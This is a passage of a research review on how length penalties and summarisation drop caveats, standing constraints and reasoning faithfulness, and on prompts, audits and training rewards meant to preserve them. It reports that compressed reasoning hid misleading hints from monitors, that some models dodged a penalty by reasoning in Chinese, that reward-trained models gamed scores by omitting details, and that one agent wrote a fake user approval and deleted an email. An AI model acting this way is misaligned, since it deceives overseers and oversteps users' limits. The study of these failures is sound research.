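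The best evidence for scaling the penalty to problem difficulty comes from Pardinas and colleagues, who trained the same 15-billion-parameter model with a fixed penalty and with a scaled one. The model scored 71.7% on AIME 2025 with the fixed penalty and 78.3% with the scaled one, and its average answer length was almost the same. On the six hardest problems, accuracy was 10% with the fixed penalty and 22% with the scaled one, which also made correct answers about 7% longer. On the 19 easiest, accuracy was 96% with the fixed penalty and 94% with the scaled one, which made correct answers slightly shorter.

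### Whether the penalty or the training is at fault

Liu and colleagues argue that the form of the penalty matters less than the rest of the training. They found three faults in the usual method:

- Cutting outputs off makes the rewards within a group noisy, so they adjusted the scale of the rewards across a whole batch of problems instead.
- Training limits how much one update can change a token's probability. This limit often fell on words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning, so they loosened it.
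- Early in training, all 16 attempts earned nothing on nearly half of the problems. Later, many problems were so easy that every attempt succeeded, which pushed the model towards ever shorter answers. They dropped both kinds.

With these changes, truncation shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's output by 77% and a 7-billion-parameter model's by 69%. Both models scored higher on all five benchmarks than models trained with earlier methods. Liu and colleagues also tried more elaborate penalties with the same changes, but those gave higher accuracy only with longer output.

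Pardinas and colleagues' result still suggests that the penalty matters, since they changed nothing else. The two findings may be compatible, because dropping problems that are too easy or too hard also adjusts for difficulty, by changing the set of problems rather than the reward.

Li and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. Average accuracy was the same (53.4%) whether they aimed the penalty at the least useful steps or spread it evenly over all the steps, but outputs were about a third longer with the even penalty.

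Truncation was less successful on a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. Its outputs became 55% shorter, but its AIME 2024 score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to training questions that were too easy for the model. They recovered the loss by applying only the largest changes from training to the original model, and outputs were still 46% shorter.

### What the shorter reasoning leaves out

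Pardinas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 divide their model's reasoning on AIME 2025 into steps and sort the steps into eight types. Training reduced the share of non-productive steps, such as repeating a result, from 21.4% to 14.2%. The share that checked a result rose from 5.3% to 8.1%, and the share that abandoned a failing approach rose from 5.6% to 6.4%. The number of steps hardly changed, but steps in correct answers became about 35% shorter. Training seems to have removed repetition and wordiness from this model's reasoning rather than checking.

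However, the penalty may not be responsible, because the comparison is between the model before and after all of its reinforcement learning. The penalty also applied only to outputs of more than 14,000 tokens. The model's answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, shrank from about 3,500 tokens to 1,900, although few of them can have been long enough to be penalized.

Liu and colleagues' truncation removed whole steps. In correct answers by the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, the average number of steps fell from 245 to 108. Words and phrases that signal doubt or a change of direction, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Not sure", fell from 85 per answer to 28. That 67% drop is only slightly larger than the drop in the length of the text, which was about 62%. Wrong answers were cut the most, from 736 steps to 131. Losing many of those steps probably did no harm,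 since models can repeat the same reasoning on problems they can't solve.

A general length penalty does not target redundant checks very well. Tan and colleagues counted how often their model rechecked its work after reaching the correct answer, and tested each part of their method separately.

| Training | Re-checks per answer | Average length (tokens) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 3.5 | 4,656 | 71.1% |
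| Less credit for re-checking only | 3.4 | 5,174 | 70.3% |
| Length penalty only | 4.8 | 4,944 | 68.9% |

The model wrote less with only the length penalty than with only the other part, but it re-checked its answers more often. It probably cut more of its other reasoning, which may be why it was less accurate.

*First Try Matters* (2025) found that when models re-check their work, they mostly confirm the answer they already had and improve it only marginally. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared outputs of similar length and found more repeated calculation and self-contradiction in the wrong ones. But *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that models reflect more as problems become more complex, so a penalty on all reflection would affect hard problems most. Li and colleagues' method can also fail to distinguish a careful check from repetition, because a check that confirms the answer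 barely changes its probability.

Removing all expressions of doubt can make a model much less accurate. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers told two models to reason without expressing doubt, then trained each on 800 of its own correct solutions. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% in one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% in the other. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 30, so the test may have been very small. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Neither experiment used a length penalty, so they show what could go wrong if a penalty removed too much doubt, but not that penalties usually remove that much.

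*Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a model wrote "wait", "maybe" and "check" less often, and "therefore" much more often, after it was trained to remove redundant reflection. These word counts don't show whether the model considered fewer alternatives or only stopped mentioning them.

### Whether the reasoning still explains the answer

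Reasoning can be short and correct without showing how the model reached its answer. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with three small models and three kinds of length pressure: truncation, a target length in the prompt (three were tried), and a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. This made 15 combinations of model and length setting.

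They measure faithfulness by how well the reasoning helps someone predict what the model will do next. Other models saw its answer to one case, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and had to predict its answer for a similar patient, both with and without seeing its reasoning on the first case.

> faithfulness = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the reasoning raises the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 80%, for example, faithfulness is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%.

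Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. For Olmo3-7B, training with a target length shortened the reasoning by about 70% and lowered faithfulness from 38.4% to around 21%. But when training rewarded Qwen3-8B for reasoning more briefly than in its other attempts, its reasoning became 65% shorter and faithfulness rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

Faithfulness fell mainly because the models became less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for prediabetic patients and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still named glucose as the main factor for prediabetic patients, but this no longer reliably predicted the answer. Across the 15 combinations, changes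 in faithfulness correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added something to the prompt that might sway the model, then checked whether another model could detect the influence from the reasoning alone. When the influence was the user's own opinion, detection barely fell, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. In one short piece of reasoning, the model began by noting that the user was "left leaning".

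After training had heavily compressed the models' reasoning, it was harder to detect misleading hints in medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer. With a target of 512 tokens, the detection score (out of 1) fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. When Qwen3-8B gave the answer the hint suggested, its reasoning left out the hint 40% of the time, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B mentioned the hint more often but presented it as agreeing with its own medical argument, which hid the hint's influence just as well.

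How much was lost depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on the final length. A short explanation from a model that was always brief can therefore be adequate, while a longer one from a model that used to write much more may be missing something important.

Earlier studies disagree about whether length penalties make models harder to monitor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite one that found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, although some models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Another found that penalties did make models harder to monitor, but only in toy tasks.

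### Caveats in final answers

There is much less evidence about the text that users read. Reward models already discourage expressions of doubt in that text. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and found that all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without those words than with them. When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

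A length penalty can add to this pressure. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with one of those reward models, subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but they expressed more confidence and were less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change.

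Without the length penalty, both confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The reward model's tendency to score hedged answers lower therefore can't explain the change by itself. Perhaps adding the penalty was enough to cause the change, because a hedge then lowered the reward both by expressing doubt and by adding tokens.

This is the most direct evidence that a length penalty can make final answers sound more certain than they should. But it comes from one small model answering from memory, and a statement of confidence differs from a caveat taken from a source. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training and found that none had enough reported evidence to tell whether it had removed a bias or replaced it with another.

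No study seems to have compared the qualifiers in a model's summaries before and after training with a length penalty. The experiments on reasoning can't substitute for that comparison, because most of them reward and grade only the final answer to a problem, and adding a caveat improves neither the reward nor the grade.

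## Can better instructions or a checking step keep the lost content?

A user or developer who can't retrain a model can change its instructions, check what it writes, or leave some text unsummarized. Each recovers some of the lost content. Leaving text unsummarized works best, but only for a small amount of text.

### Asking for each point with its context

Lee and colleagues, who found that summaries of company filings kept the results and dropped the context, tried to fix this with a new prompt. With the ordinary prompt, they asked the model for the 20 most material facts, one per bullet. With the new one, they asked for 20 points that mattered to an investment decision and told the model to give each number with the context that made it meaningful, such as the previous year's figure or the company's own forecast. They asked for a caveat only where it changed the interpretation.

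With the new prompt, 21.2% of the filing summaries led to a different decision from the full document, down from 31.5%. The summaries were almost the same length (4.2% of the source instead of 4.1%), so extra length can't explain the improvement. Even rereading the full filing changes 7.0% of decisions, so the prompt removed roughly two-fifths of the changes that summarising had added.

For earnings calls, flips fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A small gain makes sense because the ordinary summaries had already kept most of the context.

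The new prompt made several changes, which Lee and colleagues didn't test separately. It relaxed the rule against combining facts in a bullet, and it told the model that another model would judge the company from the summary alone. The benefit might be smaller if the model isn't told what the reader will use the summary for.

### Merging two summaries or choosing between them

Different models drop different facts, so a second summary may contain a caveat missing from the first. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash each write an ordinary summary, then had a model merge the two into 20 bullets. The merging model was not given the source, so it could include a caveat only if at least one summary had kept it. Its instructions also allowed cautious wording where the summaries differed, which could weaken a firm claim from the source.

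They also tried an audit, which works like this:

1. The two models each write a summary using the new prompt.
2. An agent looks for claims and omissions that differ between the summaries.
3. It searches the source for the relevant terms and reads short passages around them, making at least four such checks.
4. It chooses the summary that overstates the source less. If they are about equal, it chooses the one that covers more of the important passages.

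The table compares these methods with one that summarised each document in separate pieces. All the summaries were 4.0–4.7% as long as their sources.

| Method | Flips, filings | Flips, earnings calls | Cost, 300 filings | Cost, 297 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% | $6.69 | $3.83 |
| Ordinary prompt, document in pieces | 30.1% | 29.8% | $6.03 | $4.26 |
| Prompt asking for context | 21.2% | 22.1% | $8.06 | $3.82 |
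| Two ordinary summaries merged | 25.6% | 21.7% | $9.76 | $6.52 |
| Audit of two summaries with context | 19.5% | 19.9% | $9.07 | $7.52 |

The audit had the fewest flips, but for filings most of the reduction came from the prompt. Lee and colleagues also compared the audit with a single summary written with the same prompt, and the difference was within the margin of error for both kinds of document.

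A fairer test of the audit is whether it chooses well between two given summaries. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the decision model, choosing at random flipped the decision for 22.3% of filings, and using the audit's choice flipped it for 20.3%. Always using DeepSeek's summary would have done as well as the audit. For earnings calls, the audit (18.5%) beat both a random choice (22.2%) and always using either model's summary (21.5% and 22.6%), so it must have picked the better summary for some individual documents. However, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the decision model, the audited summaries of calls were hardly better than those from the prompt alone (21.2% against 21.9%), and the merged summaries did slightly better than both (20.5%).

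Lee and colleagues repeated the test with five possible decisions instead of three. On filings, the prompt alone did best, with 18.7% of decisions flipped against 21.3% for the audit. On earnings calls, the prompt gave no improvement, while the audit cut flips from 30.7% to 23.3%. So it seems sensible to start with the prompt and add an audit if a wrong decision would cost much more than the audit does. The audit costs two or three cents per document, including the summaries.

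In early experiments the agent could also edit the summaries. Lee and colleagues report, without figures, that the edits tended to separate facts from their context and made the decisions less faithful to the source. This is plausible, because correcting one bullet can break its link with another, and any edit can remove a hedge. The researchers therefore had the agent choose one summary and leave it unchanged. This means the agent can't restore a caveat missing from both summaries, and it probably won't detect the omission either, because it looks for disagreements between them.

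The commercial forecasting system that did worse with ordinary summaries did better with audited ones. The correlation between its forecasts and actual returns was 8.3% higher than with the full disclosures. But in production, the system goes back to the original document if the audit can't resolve a discrepancy, and this may account for some of the gain. Auditing also reduces the savings from summarising, because checking whether a summary has changed a decision requires processing the full document too.

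### Asking for the same certainty

A prompt can also ask a model to preserve how sure a claim sounds. Belem and colleagues added three sentences to their requests for paraphrases and news rewrites of scientific findings, telling the model to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". Across five models, the share of outputs that changed the certainty of the source fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

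Asking for the same meaning and no hallucinations reduced strengthening and weakening in about the same proportion, so models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. Adding the request about certainty made the two roughly equally common. With all three requests, the share of paraphrases that sounded surer than their source fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the share that sounded less sure fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%.

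Balanced errors are better than one-sided ones for somebody who reads hundreds of summaries to learn about a whole field, because their overall impression will no longer be too confident. They don't help the reader of a single summary, and about 40% of the rewrites still misstated the certainty of their source. If a model turns one patient's possible pneumonia into a definite one and another patient's definite fracture into a possible one, both reports are wrong even though the average certainty is right.

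Some of the improvement may also come from extra words. Every prompt asked for one sentence, but a model can lengthen a sentence to include a hedge, and Belem and colleagues report their matched-length comparison only for the original prompts.

They suggest checking each rewrite against its source and rejecting any that changes the certainty. They didn't test this, but their trial of GPT-5.4 mini as a judge, using an early version of its instructions, gives an idea of how well it might work. The judge detected the change in 99 of 100 sentences that a model had rewritten to be less certain and in 91 of 100 rewritten to be more certain. It also reported a change in 13 of 100 sentences rewritten to keep the same certainty.

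The false alarms would do little harm, since the model could write another version. Subtle changes are a bigger problem. When Belem and colleagues swapped the order of the two texts, the judge gave contradictory verdicts on 7–13% of the paraphrases and 10–18% of the news rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them. A stronger judge, GPT-5.1, resolved only some of these cases. Rejecting a version also can't help if the model strengthens the same sentence on every attempt.

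### Checking for what is missing

An omission leaves no words in the summary to check, so a checker has to start from the source. Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source, such as a date, and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should fall a lot if the summary includes the original date, and change little if it leaves the date out.

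In a test on 80 pairs of summaries, each with one summary that included the fact and one that left it out, the method gave a useful signal, but the score also depended on how the summary worded the fact. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, and a checker that could do that well would already be able to identify the caveats that matter.

Lin and colleagues approach that problem for hospital records by learning from the sentences that clinicians include in their own summaries. Their software needs training, but the model that writes the summary doesn't. It takes under 20 seconds and costs $0.03–0.13 per summary, about a sixth as much as having a language model score every sentence in the record. Clinicians also confirmed more meaningful omissions from its suggestions, an average of 5.6 per summary compared with 3.3 from the language model's.

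Adding five or six facts would make the summary longer, so if the length is fixed, something else has to go.

The agent software OpenClaw checks the summaries it makes when it compacts an agent's history. The default check covers the summary's structure, requests the user is still waiting on, and exact identifiers, such as file names. If the summary fails, the software has the model try again, up to a set number of times. If every attempt fails, it keeps the version with the fewest faults and warns the user that older details or requests may be missing.

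The warning is useful because a user can't otherwise see what a summary has lost. But the check doesn't explicitly cover standing instructions, so a summary could pass if it kept every file name but left out "don't delete anything until I confirm".

### Storing a user's instructions separately

Some products try to protect standing instructions by asking the summariser to keep them. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt that OpenAI's Codex uses, which contains instructions to include "constraints, or user preferences" and to be concise. Salle and colleagues also asked for this kind of content in their prompt, but their summaries still lost rules.

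Wang and colleagues, who ran the inbox experiment, tried a more forceful request, telling the summariser to preserve every constraint the user had set for the session, along with its conditions and details. In the long chats, the share of constraints that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B, but most were still lost.

Software can also improve the prompt automatically. *ACON* (2025) describes a method that finds tasks an agent completes with its full history but fails after compaction. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) explains that a language model compares the two attempts, identifies what the summary lost, and rewrites the summarising instructions. An optional second stage shortens the summaries by looking for material that successful runs didn't need. This should work well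 for facts that the task depends on. But it may overlook a ban on sending emails, since an agent can complete its task without obeying the ban, and the second stage might even treat the ban as unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues got much better results by not relying on the summariser to preserve the user's instructions. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message for an instruction meant to last, meaning one that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. When it finds one, it adds a one-sentence version to a list, and the software attaches the list to the end of every summary.

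The table shows the results, averaged over the compaction methods.

| Histories | Constraints in the summary | Constraints in the list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

For tool use, compliance with the list was even higher than the 65.1% gpt-oss-120b reached with its full history. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from putting the instruction at the end, so the model reads it just before responding.

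However, the test was easy for the extractor because each constraint began by default with "For the rest of this session", which is almost exactly the wording it looks for. Wang and colleagues give no extractor results for the 126 constraints that people had written in real software reports, whose wording fits the extractor less well. They also report the extractor's coverage, meaning how many constraints it caught, but not its precision, so it is unclear how many one-off requests it stored by mistake.

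The extractor was slightly more likely to miss the most important constraints. It kept 97.1% of preferences, such as using metric units, but only 88.2% of limits on actions, such as not sending emails. In the chats, it kept only 82.7% of these limits.

A stored instruction can also stay on the list after it no longer applies. The extractor adds instructions and avoids duplicates, but Wang and colleagues describe no step for removing anything. If a user says "wait for my approval" and later gives it, the agent may keep receiving the old instruction after every compaction. A practical version would also need to record when users change their minds.

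An agent may not follow an instruction even when it receives it. In one session of the inbox experiment, after the user had repeated the instruction, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. A tool that cannot delete anything until the user clicks a button would be safer than any wording of the instruction.

### What to keep out of the summary

Chen found that pinning, which reinserts a rule of about 47 tokens after each compaction, reduced violations from 30% to zero across seven models. The rate was also zero in another run that used five of the models and repeated each task twice as many times, with a margin of error of up to 1.4%. These rules were explicit and the agent had to act on them immediately, so the result doesn't contradict the failures in the inbox.

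Storing a rule separately also protects it when software tells the model not to treat a summary as instructions, as some software does. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reproduces a notice that the Hermes agent software places before each summary, telling the model to treat it "as background reference, NOT as active instructions". The notice is meant to stop an agent from repeating finished work, but an agent that follows it might also disregard a constraint that the summary has faithfully kept.

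Exemption suits text that is short, easy to recognise in advance and understandable on its own. A user's ban on deleting files qualifies, as would a patient's allergy or an exact file name. OpenClaw can reinsert user-chosen sections of a standing instruction file after compaction, but this is off by default.

Exempting caveats from the length limit works poorly for a company filing. They made up 25% of the facts, and each is useful only alongside the result it qualifies. If caveats take up about as much room as other facts, exempting them all would add a quarter of the source's length to a summary that is now about 4% as long as the source, making the summary about seven times as long. Asking for each result with its caveats makes more sense, because the model can then drop the caveats whose results it has left out.

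That kind of prompt keeps the summary short, but with 20 bullets, every added caveat takes space from something else. A check can find what the prompt missed, as long as it tests for the right thing and the software has a better version to fall back on. Exempting a rule is nearly certain to preserve it. Prompts and checks are less reliable, so they are better for content where an occasional loss is tolerable.

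Exemption loses its advantage if developers use it for everything. At 47 tokens each, 13 rules would be about as long as one of gpt-oss-120b's typical summaries. Chen also cites research in which coding agents broke more of their constraints as the number of requirements increased, so a long list may protect each rule less well. If the list keeps growing, the software will eventually have to summarise that too. An agent that exempts its whole history summarises nothing, so its context window stays full.

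## Do training objectives that reward faithfulness help?

Training can make short texts more accurate and more useful, but researchers don't seem to have tested an objective that directly rewards a model for keeping caveats. Part of the difficulty is that every simple reward can be gamed. A model scores best on precision alone by writing a short, safe summary, and on coverage alone by copying the whole source. Rewarding both still favors copying, because a perfect copy gets full marks for each. A length penalty discourages copying, and its size determines how much reward a fact must add to make up for the words it takes.

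### Rewards for accuracy

An early kind of reward relied on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained Google's T5 model to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence, using a separate classifier to judge entailment:

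> reward = (1 − α) × log(probability that the article entails the summary) + α × closeness to the original model

The second term stops the model from producing strange text that the classifier happens to score highly. With α at 0.1, human raters found 56.6% of the summaries fully supported by the article, up from 27.3% before this training. The summaries also became 18% shorter, but that can't explain most of the gain. If every token carried the same risk of error, cutting 18% of them would have raised the share of fully supported summaries to only about 35%.

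Still, the model partly learned to leave things out. For a gentler version of the training, Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or a cause. One summary went from "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" to just "arrested". The smallest model did this the most, writing summaries half as long as the human-written ones.

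Later researchers improved the scoring, but models could still score better by leaving out details. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, scored pairs of very similar summaries with two automatic measures and trained models only on pairs where both measures scored the same summary higher. On news articles, scores on a third measure of consistency rose from 61.9 to 86.6 (out of 100) for BART, an older summarisation model, and from 86.1 to 88.7 for Llama 3.2 3B. But when ChatGPT compared overall quality, the trained Llama won only 42% of comparisons with the version that lacked this training. Ye and colleagues found that the trained models left out details, which lowered the risk of error. They call some of these details unnecessary, but neither measure distinguishes unnecessary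 details from caveats.

Rewarding several qualities at once doesn't necessarily preserve caveats. In *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for consistency, coherence, relevance and fluency. It performed about as well as GPT-4 while writing shorter summaries, but none of the four rewards was specifically for keeping caveats.

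The same problem affects closed-book answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models often learned to avoid errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) counters this by adding a reward for detail:

> reward = correct claims ÷ (all claims + 1) + λ × log(1 + correct claims) + μ, if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's

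Because of the logarithm, the first correct claim adds 0.69λ to the middle term and the tenth adds only 0.10λ, so each additional correct claim adds less to the reward. When Amatya and colleagues repeated this training on a smaller budget, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on more general questions, about a tenth of the published gains. The answers also became less detailed.

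### Rebuilding the history from the summary

A more direct way to reward coverage is to test what someone could recover from the summary. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, did this for context compaction. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to summarise the histories of agents that search the web or write software:

1. The model summarises the older part of an agent's history.
2. Software divides that part into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random.
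3. A second model, which the training doesn't change, tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the text that is still visible.
4. A third model compares each reconstruction with the original. It scores the reconstruction's precision and its recall (another name for coverage).

> reward = average of (precision + recall) over the hidden blocks − λ × summary length ÷ maximum length

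The training needs no human-written summaries, and afterwards the developer keeps only the summariser.

The table shows how well agents did on web research (DeepSearchQA) and coding (SWE-bench Verified), and how well a model answered questions about past chats (LongMemEval-S). Compression ratios are in brackets.

| What the model read | Web research | Coding | Past chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
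| The agent's own summaries | 0.44 (9%) | 0.56 (26%) | – |
| Summaries by Qwen3.5-2B, untrained | 0.29 (8%) | 0.51 (23%) | 0.43 (6%) |
| Summaries by SumOne | 0.48 (10%) | 0.59 (31%) | 0.47 (11%) |

SumOne performed nearly as well as the full history on both agent tasks, at about a quarter of the cost. But its summaries were longer than the untrained model's on all three tests. For web research, the extra length is probably too small to explain the jump from 0.29 to 0.48. For past chats, SumOne used nearly twice as much text to gain four points, and it did worse on questions that drew on several conversations (0.41 against 0.51).

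The best evidence for the reconstruction reward is a comparison in which Zhang and colleagues kept the model, data and length penalty the same but had a judge rate each summary as a whole. The judged version scored 0.41 on web research, 0.54 on coding and 0.36 on past chats. Checking a summary for specific content therefore seems to work better than rating its overall quality, although the judged version did better on questions about information that had changed (0.71 against 0.43).

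The size of the penalty mattered too. Of the four values of λ that Zhang and colleagues tried, 0.1 worked best. Doubling it to 0.2 lowered the score on past chats from 0.47 to 0.38, which they attribute to the loss of useful information.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes a related method, which trains a summariser of reasoning text with a length penalty and a reward for letting the reasoning continue as it would have from the full text. The training did not directly reward summary quality, but the summaries scored better on every quality measure afterwards.

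### What a caveat costs

These scores don't show whether SumOne keeps caveats, but a simplified version of its reward shows when keeping one would raise the reward. Suppose that every fact counts equally, everything in the summary is accurate, λ is 0.5 and the maximum length is 1,000 tokens. A 20-token caveat then lowers the reward by 0.5 × 20 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01, and raises it by the caveat's share of the source's facts. The table compares this caveat with an eight-token statement of the result alone, such as "the drug reduced second strokes".

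| Fact | Cost | Value in a source of 50 facts | Value in a source of 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat, 20 tokens | 0.010 | 0.020 (kept) | 0.005 (dropped) |
| Result, 8 tokens | 0.004 | 0.020 (kept) | 0.005 (kept) |

With 200 facts, the highest-scoring summary gives the result without its caveat, even though only the amount of text around the caveat has changed. This is the kind of omission that misleads readers. At these settings, including a 20-token fact lowers the score once the source has more than 100 facts. With λ at 0.1, the threshold rises to 500.

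In practice, the reward for keeping a caveat could be larger or smaller. If the second model reconstructs a result without its caveat, a strict judge might mark the claim as wrong. That would lower precision as well as recall, making the caveat worth more. But a judge scoring a block of 512 tokens may not detect one missing condition, and the summary gets no reward for including a routine caveat that the second model could have guessed.

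SumOne leaves the system instructions and the task description unchanged, and adds each new summary to the earlier ones. A ban in the task description would therefore survive, but one the user adds halfway through could still disappear.

### Training a summary that keeps changing

Some methods reward summaries only for the agent's final success. *CompactionRL* (2026) gives every summary in a run the same reward, based on whether the agent completed its task. *RECAP* (2026) points out that such a reward is only a noisy signal about any single summary. The reward also gives no credit for keeping a side constraint in the summary if the agent can complete the task without it.

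Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, added rewards for each step. Their model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads a scientific paper or a conversation piece by piece and rewrites its summary after each piece, within a fixed token limit. A second model, the critic, supplies the probabilities for two rewards, which are averaged per token:

> sufficiency = log P(target, given the summary) − log P(target, given no summary)
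>
> consistency = log P(new summary, given the old summary and the new text) − log P(new summary, given neither)

The target is the answers to questions about a paper, or the user's actual goals, preferences and constraints in a conversation. If a summary raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.2 to 0.8, its sufficiency is the natural log of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.4.

A model could raise its sufficiency by inventing plausible text that points to the right answer. The consistency reward discourages this because an invented claim is no more likely given the source than without it. Jeong and colleagues argue that a reconstruction test would miss such inventions, since a false sentence beside true ones needn't make the source harder to reconstruct. This objection partly applies to SumOne, whose precision score detects an invention only if it appears in a reconstructed block.

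Both step-by-step rewards fade out around the middle of training, which leaves only the reward for the final task. The next table shows the results of removing parts of the method. In the reading test, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost a third of a point, and declining to answer scored zero. GPT-4.1 checked the claims in the final summaries.

| Rewards used | Reading score | Contradicted claims, papers | Contradicted claims, chats | Supported claims per chat summary |
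|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 54.4% | 0.65% | 7.04% | 23.1 |
| Final task and sufficiency | 51.5% | 0.56% | 6.48% | 22.0 |
| Sufficiency and consistency | 50.3% | 0.78% | 10.53% | 20.5 |
| All three | 66.4% | 1.06% | 4.27% | 40.3 |

Without the consistency reward, the share of contradicted claims in chat summaries rose from 4.27% to 6.48%. This supports using the reward, but the summaries produced with all three rewards also contained far more claims. By a rough calculation, they had about 1.9 contradicted claims each, compared with 1.6 without the consistency reward. Training therefore added many correct claims but didn't reduce the number of contradicted ones. In summaries of papers, even the share of contradicted claims was higher with the consistency reward, though all the rates were low.

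The reading scores are better evidence that training helps at a given length. The untrained model scored 31.3% with a limit of 500 tokens and 64.3% with a limit of 2,000, while the model trained with all three rewards scored 66.4% with a limit of 500. On questions that depended on technical details from early in the paper, asked after the model had rewritten its summary at least 13 times, it scored 48.6%, compared with 32.2% for the model trained on the final task alone.

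Jeong and colleagues also come closest to scoring side constraints separately. GPT-4.1 rated from 1 to 10 how well an assistant that relied on the summaries respected the user's preferences and constraints. An assistant that saw only the latest messages and no summary averaged 8.74. Summaries from a model trained with all three rewards raised that average by 0.16, while summaries from a model trained only on the final task lowered it by 0.15. The differences are small and the rating doesn't distinguish bans from preferences, but the results suggest that a bad summary can be worse than no summary.

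### Learning from marked errors

Training can target the specific words that are wrong instead of scoring a whole text. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to mark unsupported passages in about 112,000 summaries by four small models. In one summary of a chat, Robert had agreed to help "by providing the address of the store", but in the chat he had asked for the address.

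They compared three ways of using the marks, alongside ordinary training on the summaries without errors:

- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training signal for the marked words, making them less likely.
- Unlikelihood training adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each marked word, where p is the probability that the model gives it.
- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on good summaries and another on bad ones. It then adds the first copy's changes to the original model and subtracts the second's.

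Unlikelihood training was the most stable. Its penalty is 2.3 when the model gives a word a probability of 0.9 and 0.1 when the probability is 0.1, so it has little effect once a word has become unlikely. Gradient ascent has no such limit, which may be why giving it more weight eventually stopped the models from writing coherent text.

For Llama 3.1 8B on chats, the average consistency rating rose from 4.58 out of 5 with ordinary training to 4.64 with gradient ascent, 4.75 with unlikelihood training and 4.76 with task vector negation. However, GPT-4o both marked the training data and gave these ratings, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what GPT-4o rates poorly. A second measure also improved, but a third mostly didn't.

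This kind of training can't teach a model to keep caveats, because a missing caveat leaves no words to mark. It could encourage omissions, since a model that leaves out a difficult detail avoids the penalty for getting it wrong. Huang and colleagues didn't measure coverage or control for length.

### Trained prompt compressors

A prompt compressor shortens a document before a larger model reads it. Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cmprsr*, trained Qwen3-4B to do this at a requested compression ratio:

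> reward = quality + 1 − (actual ratio − requested ratio, if the text is too long)

The first measure of quality was whether a model could answer questions from the shortened text, but the compressor learned to list many possible answers instead of compressing. In the test that replaced it, the larger model summarises the full document, and quality depends on the probability the model assigns to that summary when given only the shortened text.

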